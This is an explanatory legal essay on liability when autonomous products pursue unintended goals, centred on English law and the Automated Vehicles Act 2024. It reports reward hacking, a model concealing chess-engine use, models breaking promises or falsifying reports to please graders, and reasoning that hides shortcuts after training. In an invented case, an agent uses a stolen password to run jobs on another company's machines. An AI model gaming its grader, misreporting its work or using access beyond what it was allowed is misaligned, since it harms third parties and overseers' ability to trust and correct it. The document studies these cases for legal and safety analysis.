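# Assigning legal responsibility when an autonomous product pursues unintended goals

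## What counts as an unintended goal, and the kinds of legal responsibility

The question of legal responsibility for autonomous products is who must answer when a machine that selects its own actions causes harm. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, explains in *AI and the Law* (2025) that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute one. An injured person must therefore find a the person or company behind the system. The obvious candidates are the developer, the company that trains or builds the system, and the deployer, the company or person that puts it to work, but other businesses may have supplied data, adapted the model or built it into a product. If none of them is liable, lawyers call the result a liability gap. The Law Commission does not treat every such gap as a fault in the law, since people and companies also cause plenty of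 harm for which nobody is liable.

An unintended goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards although neither its maker nor its user asked for it. The word "goal" describes a pattern of behaviour and does not imply desire or consciousness. A system has a goal in this sense if, when circumstances change, it changes its behaviour in whatever way still produces the same result. A thermostat qualifies because, if someone opens a window, it turns the heating on until the room is warm again. Products usually injure people because something in them has failed, but an autonomous product that has learned an unintended goal can do harm while everything in it works.

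### Where unintended goals come from

Many autonomous products learn by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions, receives a numerical score called a reward, and learns to repeat whatever scored well. Developers often cannot score what they care about, because it happens too rarely or is too hard to define, so they score something that usually goes along with it. This causes problems when the system can score well without achieving what the developers wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects firsthand accounts of reward hacking, in which a system finds an effective but unintended way to obtain its reward. In one, researchers trained an agent on a boat-racing game and used the game's points as the reward, assuming that points would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there indefinitely,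 catching fire and hitting other boats. It never finished the course, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

The problem can also arise when people do the scoring. In another of these accounts, people watched video of a robotic claw from a single angle and judged whether it had grasped an object. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped the judges estimate depth. But fixing one exploit may not prevent another. When a different team rewarded agents in a battle game for damaging enemy units, the agents let the enemies' shields regrow so that they could damage them again. The team patched that exploit, and the agents then found a way to break the simulator. Dharna and colleagues also point out that the reward alone did not produce the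 circling boat. Without a lagoon and reappearing targets, the same reward would probably have been harmless. This makes it harder for a court to identify the decision that went wrong, because one company may have written the reward and another supplied the surroundings.

An unintended goal can also arise when the reward is correct. Training shows a system only some of the situations it will meet, and several goals may fit all of them equally well. When the system learns the wrong one, researchers call it goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines this by two conditions: in a new setting the system still has the abilities it would need for the intended goal, but its behaviour fits a different goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In one of them, an agent learned to play a game in which it had to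 reach a coin. During training the coin always lay at the far end of the level, so reaching the coin and reaching the end required the same behaviour. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran skilfully past it to the end.

The two sources often occur together. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a hypothetical programming system whose reward depends on how many of its code changes a company accepts. The reward is slightly wrong because reviewers sometimes accept code with subtle faults. The reward also doesn't determine whether the system learns to write good code or to get code accepted, and the difference may show only after the company, satisfied with the results, gives the system more permissions and less supervision.

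That delay matters a great deal in law, because a developer may have tested its product thoroughly and found no problem. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) notes that a model pursuing its grader's approval behaves identically to one pursuing the intended aim as long as the grader rewards the right things. To tell the two apart, the experimenters trained models on synthetic documents that changed what the models treated as the grader's preferences, and made those preferences conflict with what users or developers wanted. Snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model often followed the grader's preferences, and did so more as training went on. That run contained no safety training, so the result is little guide to how common the problem is in products on sale, but it does show that good behaviour under test is weaker evidence of a good goal than it seems.

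### Breakdowns, misuse, interference and side effects

A product that fails because a part breaks, such as a van that hits a wall when its steering seizes, is not pursuing an unintended goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes acting incompetently in new conditions from competently pursuing the wrong goal. The distinction matters because better planning tends to fix incompetence but can make a wrong goal more dangerous. It is also hard to apply. According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), a system with the wrong goal will often perform badly too, and the published examples do not prove conclusively that the system had learned a different goal. Proving what goal a particular product was pursuing therefore requires its own methods.

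Misuse occurs when a user deliberately uses a system to cause harm that its developer did not intend. Interference occurs when an outsider alters the software, feeds it false sensor readings or plants instructions in a document that the system will read. In both cases someone sought the harmful outcome, and that person is the natural first target of any claim. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued one on harm that nobody caused deliberately. According to Slaughter and May's summary, *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company should have prevented the misuse. If the AI acted autonomously, the company could be liable unless the harm was unforeseeable.

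An unintended goal is hardest to distinguish from an instruction carried out with bad side effects. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of an assistant that makes a joke about death to a user who, unknown to the assistant, is at a funeral. The assistant was still doing what its user wanted, and the harm came from circumstances it had no information about. With an unintended goal, the cause lies in the system or its training. The harm itself need not be the goal. A machine that injures someone only as a by-product of pursuing another outcome still has an unintended goal if people had not asked for that outcome.

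### Compensation, regulation and criminal guilt

Where no contract settles the matter, the most common route to compensation in English law is negligence. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care, breached it, and thereby caused the loss. The harm must also be foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected this kind of harm. The Law Commission gives the example of a well-tested domestic robot that injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can discover. Injury of that general kind is probably foreseeable, even if it was very unlikely and its mechanism remains unknown. The makers may still not be liable, because they may have taken every reasonable precaution.

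Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm without proof that the payer was at fault. It is the exception, since loss that arises without fault ordinarily stays with whoever suffers it. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the Taskforce's view that liability without fault generally arises only under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, typically where a company has embedded the AI in a physical product. A claimant under that Act need not show carelessness but must show a defect, which is a failing in the product's safety. A company can also be vicariously liable, which means liable without personal fault for a wrong that someone else, such as an employee, committed. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains the Taskforce's conclusion that vicarious liability cannot arise from the acts of an AI tool, because the tool is not a person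 who can commit a wrong.

A company can also be responsible to a regulator, which can act without a victim bringing a claim. The regulator grants permission to operate, attaches conditions, and can investigate, fine or suspend a company that breaks them, sometimes before anyone is harmed. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, a self-driving vehicle commits a traffic infraction if it does something that would be an offence or incur a penalty charge if a person were in control. A company that the authorities have identified in advance faces the consequences. A regulatory fine ordinarily goes to the state, so an injured person may still need a separate claim to recover any money.

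Criminal guilt requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and, for most offences, a particular state of mind. The Law Commission illustrates the difficulty with an invented company whose AI system writes to investors unsupervised. The system learns that false statements bring in more investment, and sends them. Making such statements is an offence only if someone makes them knowingly or recklessly. No employee read the messages, so it is difficult to say that the company knew they were false. The company was reckless only if it was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably. A company's guilt usually depends on the state of mind of someone within it, and there may be no one who had the required state of mind.

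Intention matters much more in a prosecution than in a negligence claim. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, trace the concern with intention to human liberty. If people risked punishment for every harm they failed to foresee, they would avoid much innocent and valuable activity. A claim for compensation is about who should bear a loss that has already happened, and judges can settle that by comparing the defendant's conduct with a reasonable person's. But some civil claims, such as deceit, do depend on what the defendant knew or believed, and some crimes, such as causing death by careless driving, don't require any intention to harm.

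An AI system has no liberty of this kind to protect, so Ayres and Balkin propose that the law presume AI programs to intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, and hold the people behind them to objective standards of care. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) is more selective, offering factors for deciding when to treat AI conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose, without granting the system any legal status. Both are proposals to change the law. English law currently depends on what the relevant person knew, and showing that a system reliably steered towards some outcome does not prove that knowledge. Attributing intention to a machine is also easier to defend when the result is compensation rather than a criminal conviction. The two applications that Ayres and Balkin work out in detail, defamation and copyright, mainly concern compensation.

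### Two invented cases

In the invented **van case**, a delivery company runs a driverless van on British streets. The van's developer trained its driving system to avoid near misses, but counted only those recorded in the van's log. On one street, low sun keeps near misses out of the log. The system learns to prefer that street because its record looks cleanest there, and the van hits a cyclist on it. The cyclist's injuries cause £400,000 in losses. No part of the van had broken and nobody had tampered with it. The developer wanted safe driving but rewarded a clean log, much as the people watching the robotic claw rewarded it for appearing to grasp an object.

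Several companies might have to answer for this. The developer chose the reward. A separate manufacturer may have built the van, and a supplier may have provided the cameras or the logging software. The delivery company is the deployer. The Automated Vehicles Act adds two roles. The authorised self-driving entity answers for how an authorised vehicle drives. The no-user-in-charge operator is licensed to detect and respond to problems on journeys without a user-in-charge, meaning a person aboard who is in a position to control the vehicle while it drives itself. The van has no user-in-charge. One company may hold several of these roles. An insurer may also have to pay, and carelessness by the cyclist could reduce the award.

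**The computing-bill case (invented).** A firm tells an AI agent to cut the firm's computing bill. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by acting on software or the world with little human input. The agent finds a password for another company's machines and uses it to run the firm's jobs there, which lowers the firm's bill but costs the other company £400,000. Because nobody is injured and no machine is damaged, this is a pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. The cyclist's loss is the same size but follows from an injury.

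The unauthorised use of someone else's machines was how the agent made the saving, so it is not well described as a bad side effect of carrying out the firm's instruction, though the firm could argue that it was. The agent steered towards a low figure on the firm's invoice, regardless of who paid for the computing. Either source of unintended goals could explain this. The developer may have rewarded lower bills without checking how the agent achieved them, or every lower bill in training may have come from a legitimate saving.

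Here the candidates are the developer of the underlying model, any separate company that built the agent around it, the firm that deployed it, the employee who gave the instruction, and whoever left the password within reach. The company that owns the machines may also face questions about its own security. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, involved OpenAI's agents in much larger numbers. When many agents are involved, it can be hard to establish whose agent did what, which has to be settled before a court can decide which company should answer for an agent's conduct. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder who accepts an offer to speed up the home internet connection. Seventeen copies of one agent work with systems from other developers, and the home network ends up using a defence contractor's network without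 permission. By the time investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody will admit that the one that approved the change was theirs.

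## Finding out what the product was pursuing

A broken part, a hacked system, a badly worded instruction and an unintended goal can all cause the same collision, but the law may hold a different company responsible in each case. Investigators therefore have to find out which one caused it, and the system's behavior on the day is rarely enough to tell. To identify an unintended goal, they need to know what the system would have done in different circumstances. Testing that requires the original system, a good record of its surroundings and, usually, help from the company that built it.

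### The order of the investigation

Investigators start by preserving evidence, because some of it may be lost within a week. Developers update autonomous products often, and an updated model may behave differently from the old one. Investigators need the exact version that caused the harm, including its weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. They also need its settings, the software around it and the raw sensor data.

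For vehicles, regulators are standardising part of this record. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes draft United Nations guidelines on what a self-driving vehicle must store. The vehicle would log when it starts and stops driving itself, begins an emergency manoeuvre and detects a collision. Around the time of a collision, it would also store sensor data and the acceleration, braking and steering that the driving system requested. The department was considering requiring companies to keep the data needed for insurance claims for 39 months. That covers the three years an injured person has to bring a claim, plus three months to retrieve the data.

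In the van case, these records would show how the van moved as it hit the cyclist, but not why it was on that street. Explaining that requires months of route choices and a source other than the van's own log, such as street cameras or complaints from cyclists, because the log is the measure that went wrong. Near misses that appear in those sources but not in the log are an early sign of an unintended goal, particularly if the van kept choosing that street.

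The next step is to reconstruct what people asked for from the developer's specification, the deployer's settings and any commands sent before the event. Behavior caused by unclear instructions can look very like the pursuit of an unintended goal. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model played chess after being told that the test measured its ability. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final output. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. In five further games, Astra never used the engine, and it lost. The sample is small, and the definition may simply have worked as a warning, but the result suggests that some apparent cheating depends on how people phrase the task.

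If the delivery company told the van to favour streets with few recorded near misses, the van was following a poor instruction. If the company asked only for prompt and safe deliveries, no instruction explains why the van favoured those streets, and it is more likely that the van was pursuing an unintended goal.

Investigators then look for a fault or interference. Engineers test the cameras, brakes and steering, compare the installed software with the version the developer released, and search the access records for outsiders. With an AI agent, they must also check for instructions that someone planted in a document or web page. Working parts and unaltered software point towards an unintended goal, and so does competent behaviour. Failing steering, for example, would not bring the van back to the same street every sunny morning. Glare from the low sun may also have hidden the cyclist from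 the cameras, which could explain why the van failed to stop but not why it kept taking that street. A court might treat both the glare and the unintended goal as causes of the injury.

Investigators next examine the training record to find openings for reward hacking. The record consists of the code that calculated the reward, the situations used in training, and the developer's test results. Suppose that over a thousand trips the sunny street produces ten near misses but the log records only two, while a parallel street produces five and the log records them all. If the reward deducts one point for each recorded near miss, the sunny street scores three points higher, although it is twice as dangerous.

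This shows what training encouraged, but the system may have learned something else, as the agent that ran past the coin did. Researchers are trying to make this step more exact. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Methods like this might one day let an expert witness estimate how much a given reward contributed to a habit.

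The best evidence comes from rerunning the preserved system with only one incentive changed. In a simulator, the investigator could restore the missing near misses to the van's record of the sunny street. If the van moves to the parallel street, its choice was following the record. The investigator should then leave the record clean and make the sunny street more dangerous in ways the van's sensors can detect. If the van still chooses that street, it is not steering towards safety. Other explanations need their own reruns. For example, if the sunny street is also shorter, the investigator can lengthen it and see whether the van still chooses it.

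Sometimes editing the record will change nothing, because training has fixed the preference in the weights and the van no longer uses the record. The developer would then have to train a second copy on a complete log and see whether the preference disappears. This is expensive, and no one else may be able to do it. Many systems also behave somewhat randomly, so a single rerun proves little, and a simulator may leave out the detail that mattered. A civil court can accept some of this doubt, because it only has to decide which explanation is more likely than not.

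### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

Many AI agents write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Investigators should read it. If the agent in the computing-bill case wrote that using another company's password was the cheapest way to run the jobs, that would be good evidence of what its behaviour was responding to. The absence of any such statement would prove much less.

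Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports a test in which researchers gave models a hint to the answer and checked whether the models' reasoning mentioned it. When the models used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. Those models are now old, but the problem persists. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading the internal activity of the newer Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes. These signs appeared even when the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

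Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give Google's account of a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to that reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61 percent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, so the penalty is the likely cause.

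Anyone reading only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts. A well-meaning developer can therefore damage its own evidence by training a model not to write about bad behaviour, so investigators should ask whether any part of training scored the reasoning itself. Design changes may also make the reasoning less reliable as evidence. *anthropic has some alignment problems* relays a report by The Information that OpenAI is using a technique called recurrent depth, which can make written reasoning less faithful, although the report found no such problem with Astra in practice.

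### Testing which side a model takes

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes a way to rerun a language model with one incentive changed. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the automated grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then did the same task, and the difference in their behaviour measured how far the model followed the grader's preference over the leadership's.

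The researchers described the grader's preference in documents rather than stating it in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise a test and act accordingly. The documents also described another authority with a conflicting preference, because a model trying to please its users might otherwise assume that they shared the grader's preference.

In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping the promise and finishing the work. A late o3 snapshot, without safety training, broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9 percent of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early snapshot, the rates were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second task, which gave the model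 an incentive to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

The researchers also checked the method on models whose aims they already knew. They trained versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership, and the method usually identified the right one. However, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version rather than to the method, which is plausible but also favours their method. They then tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to exploit its grader. On a harmless choice of coding style, its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the same kind of training raised the shift only from 2 points to 15.

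For the computing-bill case, an expert could train one copy of the agent to believe that its grader checks only the invoice, and another to believe that the grader also checks permission to use the machines. If only the first copy used the stolen password, the agent's respect for other people's property would depend on whether it believed the grader checked permission. This would be evidence only of a general tendency, so the owner of the machines would still have to connect it to the particular event. The researchers limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The method also requires access to the weights and the ability to retrain them, which an injured person will almost never have.

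### Who must hand over the record

For authorised vehicles, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the government strong powers to obtain this material from "regulated bodies", meaning the authorised self-driving entity and the licensed no-user-in-charge operator. Under section 14, the rules for these bodies may require them to collect information and share it with public authorities or private businesses, including insurers. Under section 15, the rules may also require each body to nominate a consenting individual to be responsible for the information it gives the government.

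If the van commits a traffic infraction, section 16 lets the Secretary of State investigate "whether, how or why" it happened. The word "why" extends the investigation beyond the collision to the van's reward and training. An information notice under section 17 can demand documents and require the company to convert data into a different form, which helps when only the company's own software can read the files. An interview notice under section 18 requires the company to produce a person to answer questions. It can cover anyone who does or once did paid work for the company, even someone with no other connection to the United Kingdom, so the engineer who wrote the van's reward could be interviewed by video from California. In most prosecutions of the interviewee, prosecutors cannot use the answers.

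Three offences support these duties.

| Section | Conduct | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Failing to comply with a notice, giving false or misleading answers, or destroying information to defeat a notice | 2 years |
| 24 | Giving the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, failing to provide such information when required, or destroying it to keep it from the government | 5 years |
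| 25 | Committing a section 24 offence that conceals a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, where an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone | 14 years |

A company cannot go to prison, so the Act also makes individuals liable. Under section 26, the nominated individual is also guilty of the company's offence under section 20 or 24 unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to prevent it. Under section 27, a senior manager is also guilty if they consented to or connived in the offence. Since section 25 applies to anyone who has committed the section 24 offence, the 14-year maximum sentence appears to apply to these individuals too.

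Section 24 fits unintended goals well because it covers companies that are still applying for authorisation and applies even if a company did not know its information was misleading. If the van's developer based its application on a log that omitted near misses in low sun, it gave the government misleading information about safety. It would then have to prove that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. This gives developers a strong reason to check their measurements against an independent source before relying on them.

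Sections 60 to 68 create a separate body of inspectors, modelled on those who investigate air, rail and marine accidents. Their statutory purpose is to find causes and reduce future harm, not to establish blame or liability. Unlike the regulator, they can demand information directly from any person, such as a separate supplier that wrote the van's logging software. They can also order people not to disturb evidence, and can search premises, normally with a warrant. Anyone who obstructs them, or knowingly or recklessly misleads them, faces up to two years in prison.

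The inspectors may well discover the van's preference for a clean log, but their findings may be of limited use to the cyclist. Their report may contain facts from which a reader could infer liability, but it cannot give an opinion on liability, and the Act leaves the question of whether courts may see the report to later regulations. Inspectors commit an offence if they disclose, without authority, what they obtain. The Department for Transport also plans a firewall to stop the regulator from taking evidence from them, on the theory that people speak more freely to an investigator who cannot punish them. The cyclist may have to rely on court-ordered disclosure of the underlying documents, or on any presumptions that help claimants in product cases.

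### What Cruise left out

Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors, provides an example of the kind of conduct these offences are aimed at. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The next day, Cruise left the dragging out of its report to the federal safety regulator.

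California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later in October 2023. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to show regulators the full video in meetings but had not told them about the dragging. In some of those meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept the regulators from seeing the video clearly. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

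The account left out what mattered most for understanding the software. The first impact followed another driver's collision, but the robotaxi then pulled over because its system had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. That was a mistake rather than an unintended goal, but a company could hide an unintended goal in the same way, by describing the collision accurately and omitting what the system did next. In Britain, a report like Cruise's could fall under section 24. Section 25 would become relevant if the omission kept regulators from seeing the danger and another vehicle then dragged someone else.

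### Powers over general AI agents

No British statute gives investigators comparable powers over AI agents as such. The Information Commissioner can demand information where an agent has handled personal data, and the police can seek documents when they suspect a crime. In the computing-bill case they might suspect unauthorised access to a computer, but they could end the investigation early because it would be hard to find a person with a guilty mind. Otherwise the owner of the machines must sue and ask the court to order disclosure. By then the firm that deployed the agent may have deleted its logs, and the developer may have retired the model.

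The European Union's AI Act goes further. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model, and Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, which can include access to source code. A provider that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these powers are meant for checking whether the provider meets its duties under the Act and for investigating very large-scale risks. They do not extend to the logs of the firm that deployed the agent, and they carry no prison terms. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain critical safety incidents within 15 days, but an unauthorised £400,000 computing bill is unlikely to count as one.

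Outside investigators of AI agents depend heavily on the consent of the companies involved. METR, the non-profit evaluator that examined the conduct of OpenAI's agents after the July 2026 break-in, cannot legally compel a company to give it anything.

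## Duties under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act

In the computing-bill case, the owner of the machines would first have to work out which company to pursue. For self-driving vehicles, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* settles much of that question in advance by requiring a named company to take responsibility for how a vehicle drives before it may drive itself on a British road. If the vehicle breaks a traffic rule, the Secretary of State for Transport can impose sanctions on that company without showing that anyone there was careless. The Secretary of State will exercise some of these powers through bodies such as the Vehicle Certification Agency. Much of the detail depends on regulations that ministers have yet to make.

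### Passing the self-driving test

To be authorised, a vehicle must pass the self-driving test in section 1. Its designers must have intended at least one of its features to let it travel autonomously, and that feature must be able to do so safely and legally. A feature is something the vehicle's equipment can do, such as driving on motorways or parking itself. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls its motion and nobody is watching it or the road in order to step in immediately. A car whose driver has to keep watch therefore fails the test.

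Under the Act, a vehicle drives "safely" if it meets an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" if its risk of breaking traffic rules is acceptably low. The regulator can therefore authorise a vehicle that will occasionally break a rule, but can still impose sanctions when it does.

The regulator assesses whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally in particular places and conditions, which the authorisation must specify. The government's explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), give the example of a vehicle that can drive itself only on motorways in daylight. In the van case, the regulator could authorise driving on a town's streets except on mornings with low sun. It would probably not think to exclude those mornings, because the developer's application would rely on a log in which they looked safe.

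The regulator must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles when deciding what is safe enough. Section 2 requires ministers to frame these principles with the aim that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use will make British roads safer.

The government published a draft in June 2026. Its consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), sets the standard at the lowest level the Act allows, equivalence to careful and competent drivers. This is still better than the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard unambitious for such capable machines. The government replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard. It also noted that draft United Nations rules use the same standard as the government's,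 and that asking for more could delay the vehicles and any safety benefits.

The government also decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early deployments will be too small to produce statistically significant results, and collision figures become available only after the regulator has made its decision. An average can also obscure an unintended goal. The consultation paper cites research by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, which found 82 percent fewer injury crashes with cyclists than human drivers would have had, but a fleet with that average could still tend to choose one dangerous street.

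Instead, the draft describes how a careful and competent vehicle should behave. In shortened form, its ten principles are:

1. Follow traffic law and the Highway Code.
2. Keep control of the vehicle at all times.
3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards.
4. Adapt to the road and the weather.
5. Behave predictably and signal clearly.
6. Improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group.
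7. Interact safely with other road users, particularly the most vulnerable.
8. Interact safely with the emergency services.
9. Drive autonomously only within the limits of the design.
10. Suit the territory, and base any comparison with human drivers on unimpaired, law-abiding British ones.

If the van drove into low sun without slowing and hit the cyclist, it fell short of principles 3, 4 and 7. Principle 6 comes closest to addressing the unintended goal because it includes seeking to minimise risk to other road users, which a vehicle can do partly by choosing a safer street. But the principles are guidance for the regulator. Falling short of one is not in itself a ground for sanctions, though the consultation paper says the principles could inform decisions about them. The paper also leaves out explainability, the ability to account for what a vehicle did, on the grounds that other parts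 of the framework can deal with it better.

Judging vehicles by their behaviour can miss unintended goals, a weakness shared by all testing for such goals. An examiner could watch the van give way, signal and pass cyclists correctly on every street in the test without noticing its preference. That preference would appear only if someone compared the van's routes over many journeys and looked for what the chosen streets had in common.

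### The companies that answer for the vehicle

Under section 6, every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity at all times. The regulator records this company's name in a public register, and the authorisation takes effect only when it appears there. The company has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. According to the Department for Transport, this responsibility lasts for the vehicle's whole life, even if it is sold. The explanatory notes suggest that ministers could also require the company to keep the vehicle legal when traffic laws change.

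The company must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. The department wants it to have enough money to keep updating the software, respond to the regulator and pay any penalties, though an overdraft or insurance might count towards this. The company might also have to submit a safety management system that shows who is responsible for what. If it gives up the role, the Act treats it as still holding the role for anything that happened while it did, so it can still be sanctioned.

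In the van case, the developer of the driving system is the obvious choice for the authorised self-driving entity, since it can retrain the van, but the van's manufacturer could take the role instead. The supplier of the logging software would have no such role. If a fault in that software had hidden the near misses, the regulator would still act against the authorised self-driving entity, which could then try to recover its losses from the supplier under their contract. The regulator therefore does not have to divide the blame between companies before it can act.

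Because nobody aboard the van can take control, it would also need a no-user-in-charge operator. Section 12 lets ministers set up a licensing scheme that requires these operators to detect and respond to problems. Operators must meet the same broad conditions of repute, finance and competence. Much of their work, such as tracking, maintaining and insuring the vehicles, resembles that of a bus company. The delivery company could hold the licence itself or hire a specialist.

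An operator should notice a van that has stopped across a junction or reported a blocked camera, but is much less likely to notice that a van favours a street for the wrong reason. On any one journey, the van takes a lawful route, delivers its parcels and logs no faults. Because the problem becomes visible only across hundreds of journeys, it fits more naturally within the authorised self-driving entity's continuing duty to keep the van safe than within the operator's duty, which concerns problems that arise during a journey.

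The Act also makes it a crime to use a vehicle with nobody in a position to control it, unless an authorised no-user-in-charge feature is engaged and a licensed operator is overseeing the journey. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or five years if the vehicle seriously injures someone and life if it kills someone. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that the conditions were not met.

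### The person in the driving seat

Some self-driving vehicles will still need a person for part of the journey. A crash in Tempe, Arizona, showed what can happen to that person under ordinary criminal law. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious US crashes, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software kept changing its classification of her, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing.

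Uber employed a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road and take over if necessary. The board found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone, and gave this distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber for poorly assessing the risks and supervising its safety drivers. In 2019 prosecutors announced that they had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

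The Act protects some people in the driving seat from this outcome, but it would not have protected Vasquez. The Uber car needed someone to monitor it, so it could not have passed the self-driving test. A safety driver in a similar British trial would still legally be the driver. Once the regulator has decided that nobody needs to watch the road, the law does not punish a person for failing to prevent what the vehicle does.

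Under section 47, a user-in-charge does not commit an offence that arises from the way the vehicle drives itself. The immunity covers steering, speed, signals and lights, and extends to offences as serious as causing death by dangerous driving. According to the explanatory notes, it is needed in practice because many traffic offences require no proof of fault. Without it, a person could be guilty of speeding when the car was controlling its own speed.

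The immunity does not cover the person's fitness to drive. A user-in-charge must hold a licence, stay awake and sober, and remain in a position to take control. They may watch the car's built-in screen but may not use a mobile phone. If an authorised car killed a pedestrian while its user-in-charge was looking at a phone, that person could face a charge for using the phone but not for the death.

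The most important exception in section 48 concerns a transition demand, the vehicle's request that the person take control within a set time. Someone who ignores a proper demand becomes responsible once the time runs out. Even then, the immunity continues if the offence results from the vehicle failing to deal safely with a person who does not respond. The Act does not specify how long the person must have. A United Nations regulation for lane-keeping systems requires at least ten seconds, while the draft rules for automated driving would let manufacturers choose the length but require them to justify it.

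Users-in-charge also remain liable for parking offences if they choose to leave the vehicle, and for offences arising from unpaid tolls or charges. They lose the immunity if they tamper with the vehicle to make it drive itself in places or conditions outside its authorisation, or if they know that someone else has done so.

If a developer penalises a driving system only for collisions that happen while the system is in control, it might learn the unintended goal of handing over to the person in the car just before a collision. The Act gives that person some protection. The transition demand has to meet the authorisation requirements, which must aim to give the person long enough to prepare. If they take over in time but cannot avoid an offence that the car's earlier driving brought about, they keep the immunity as long as they drove as well as a careful and competent driver could. However,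 section 51 requires anyone relying on the immunity to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the relevant time. The best evidence would probably be the vehicle's records, which the authorised self-driving entity may hold.

### What counts as a traffic infraction

The Act makes a company responsible for bad driving, because the immunity would otherwise leave nobody answerable. Section 44(2) does this through the traffic infraction, which covers anything the vehicle does while driving itself that would be an offence or incur a penalty charge if an individual were in control. For offences, section 44(3) adds the assumption that "nothing can be proved about the mental state" of this imaginary individual. The regulator therefore decides whether a person whose thoughts are unknown would be guilty if they had driven as the vehicle did.

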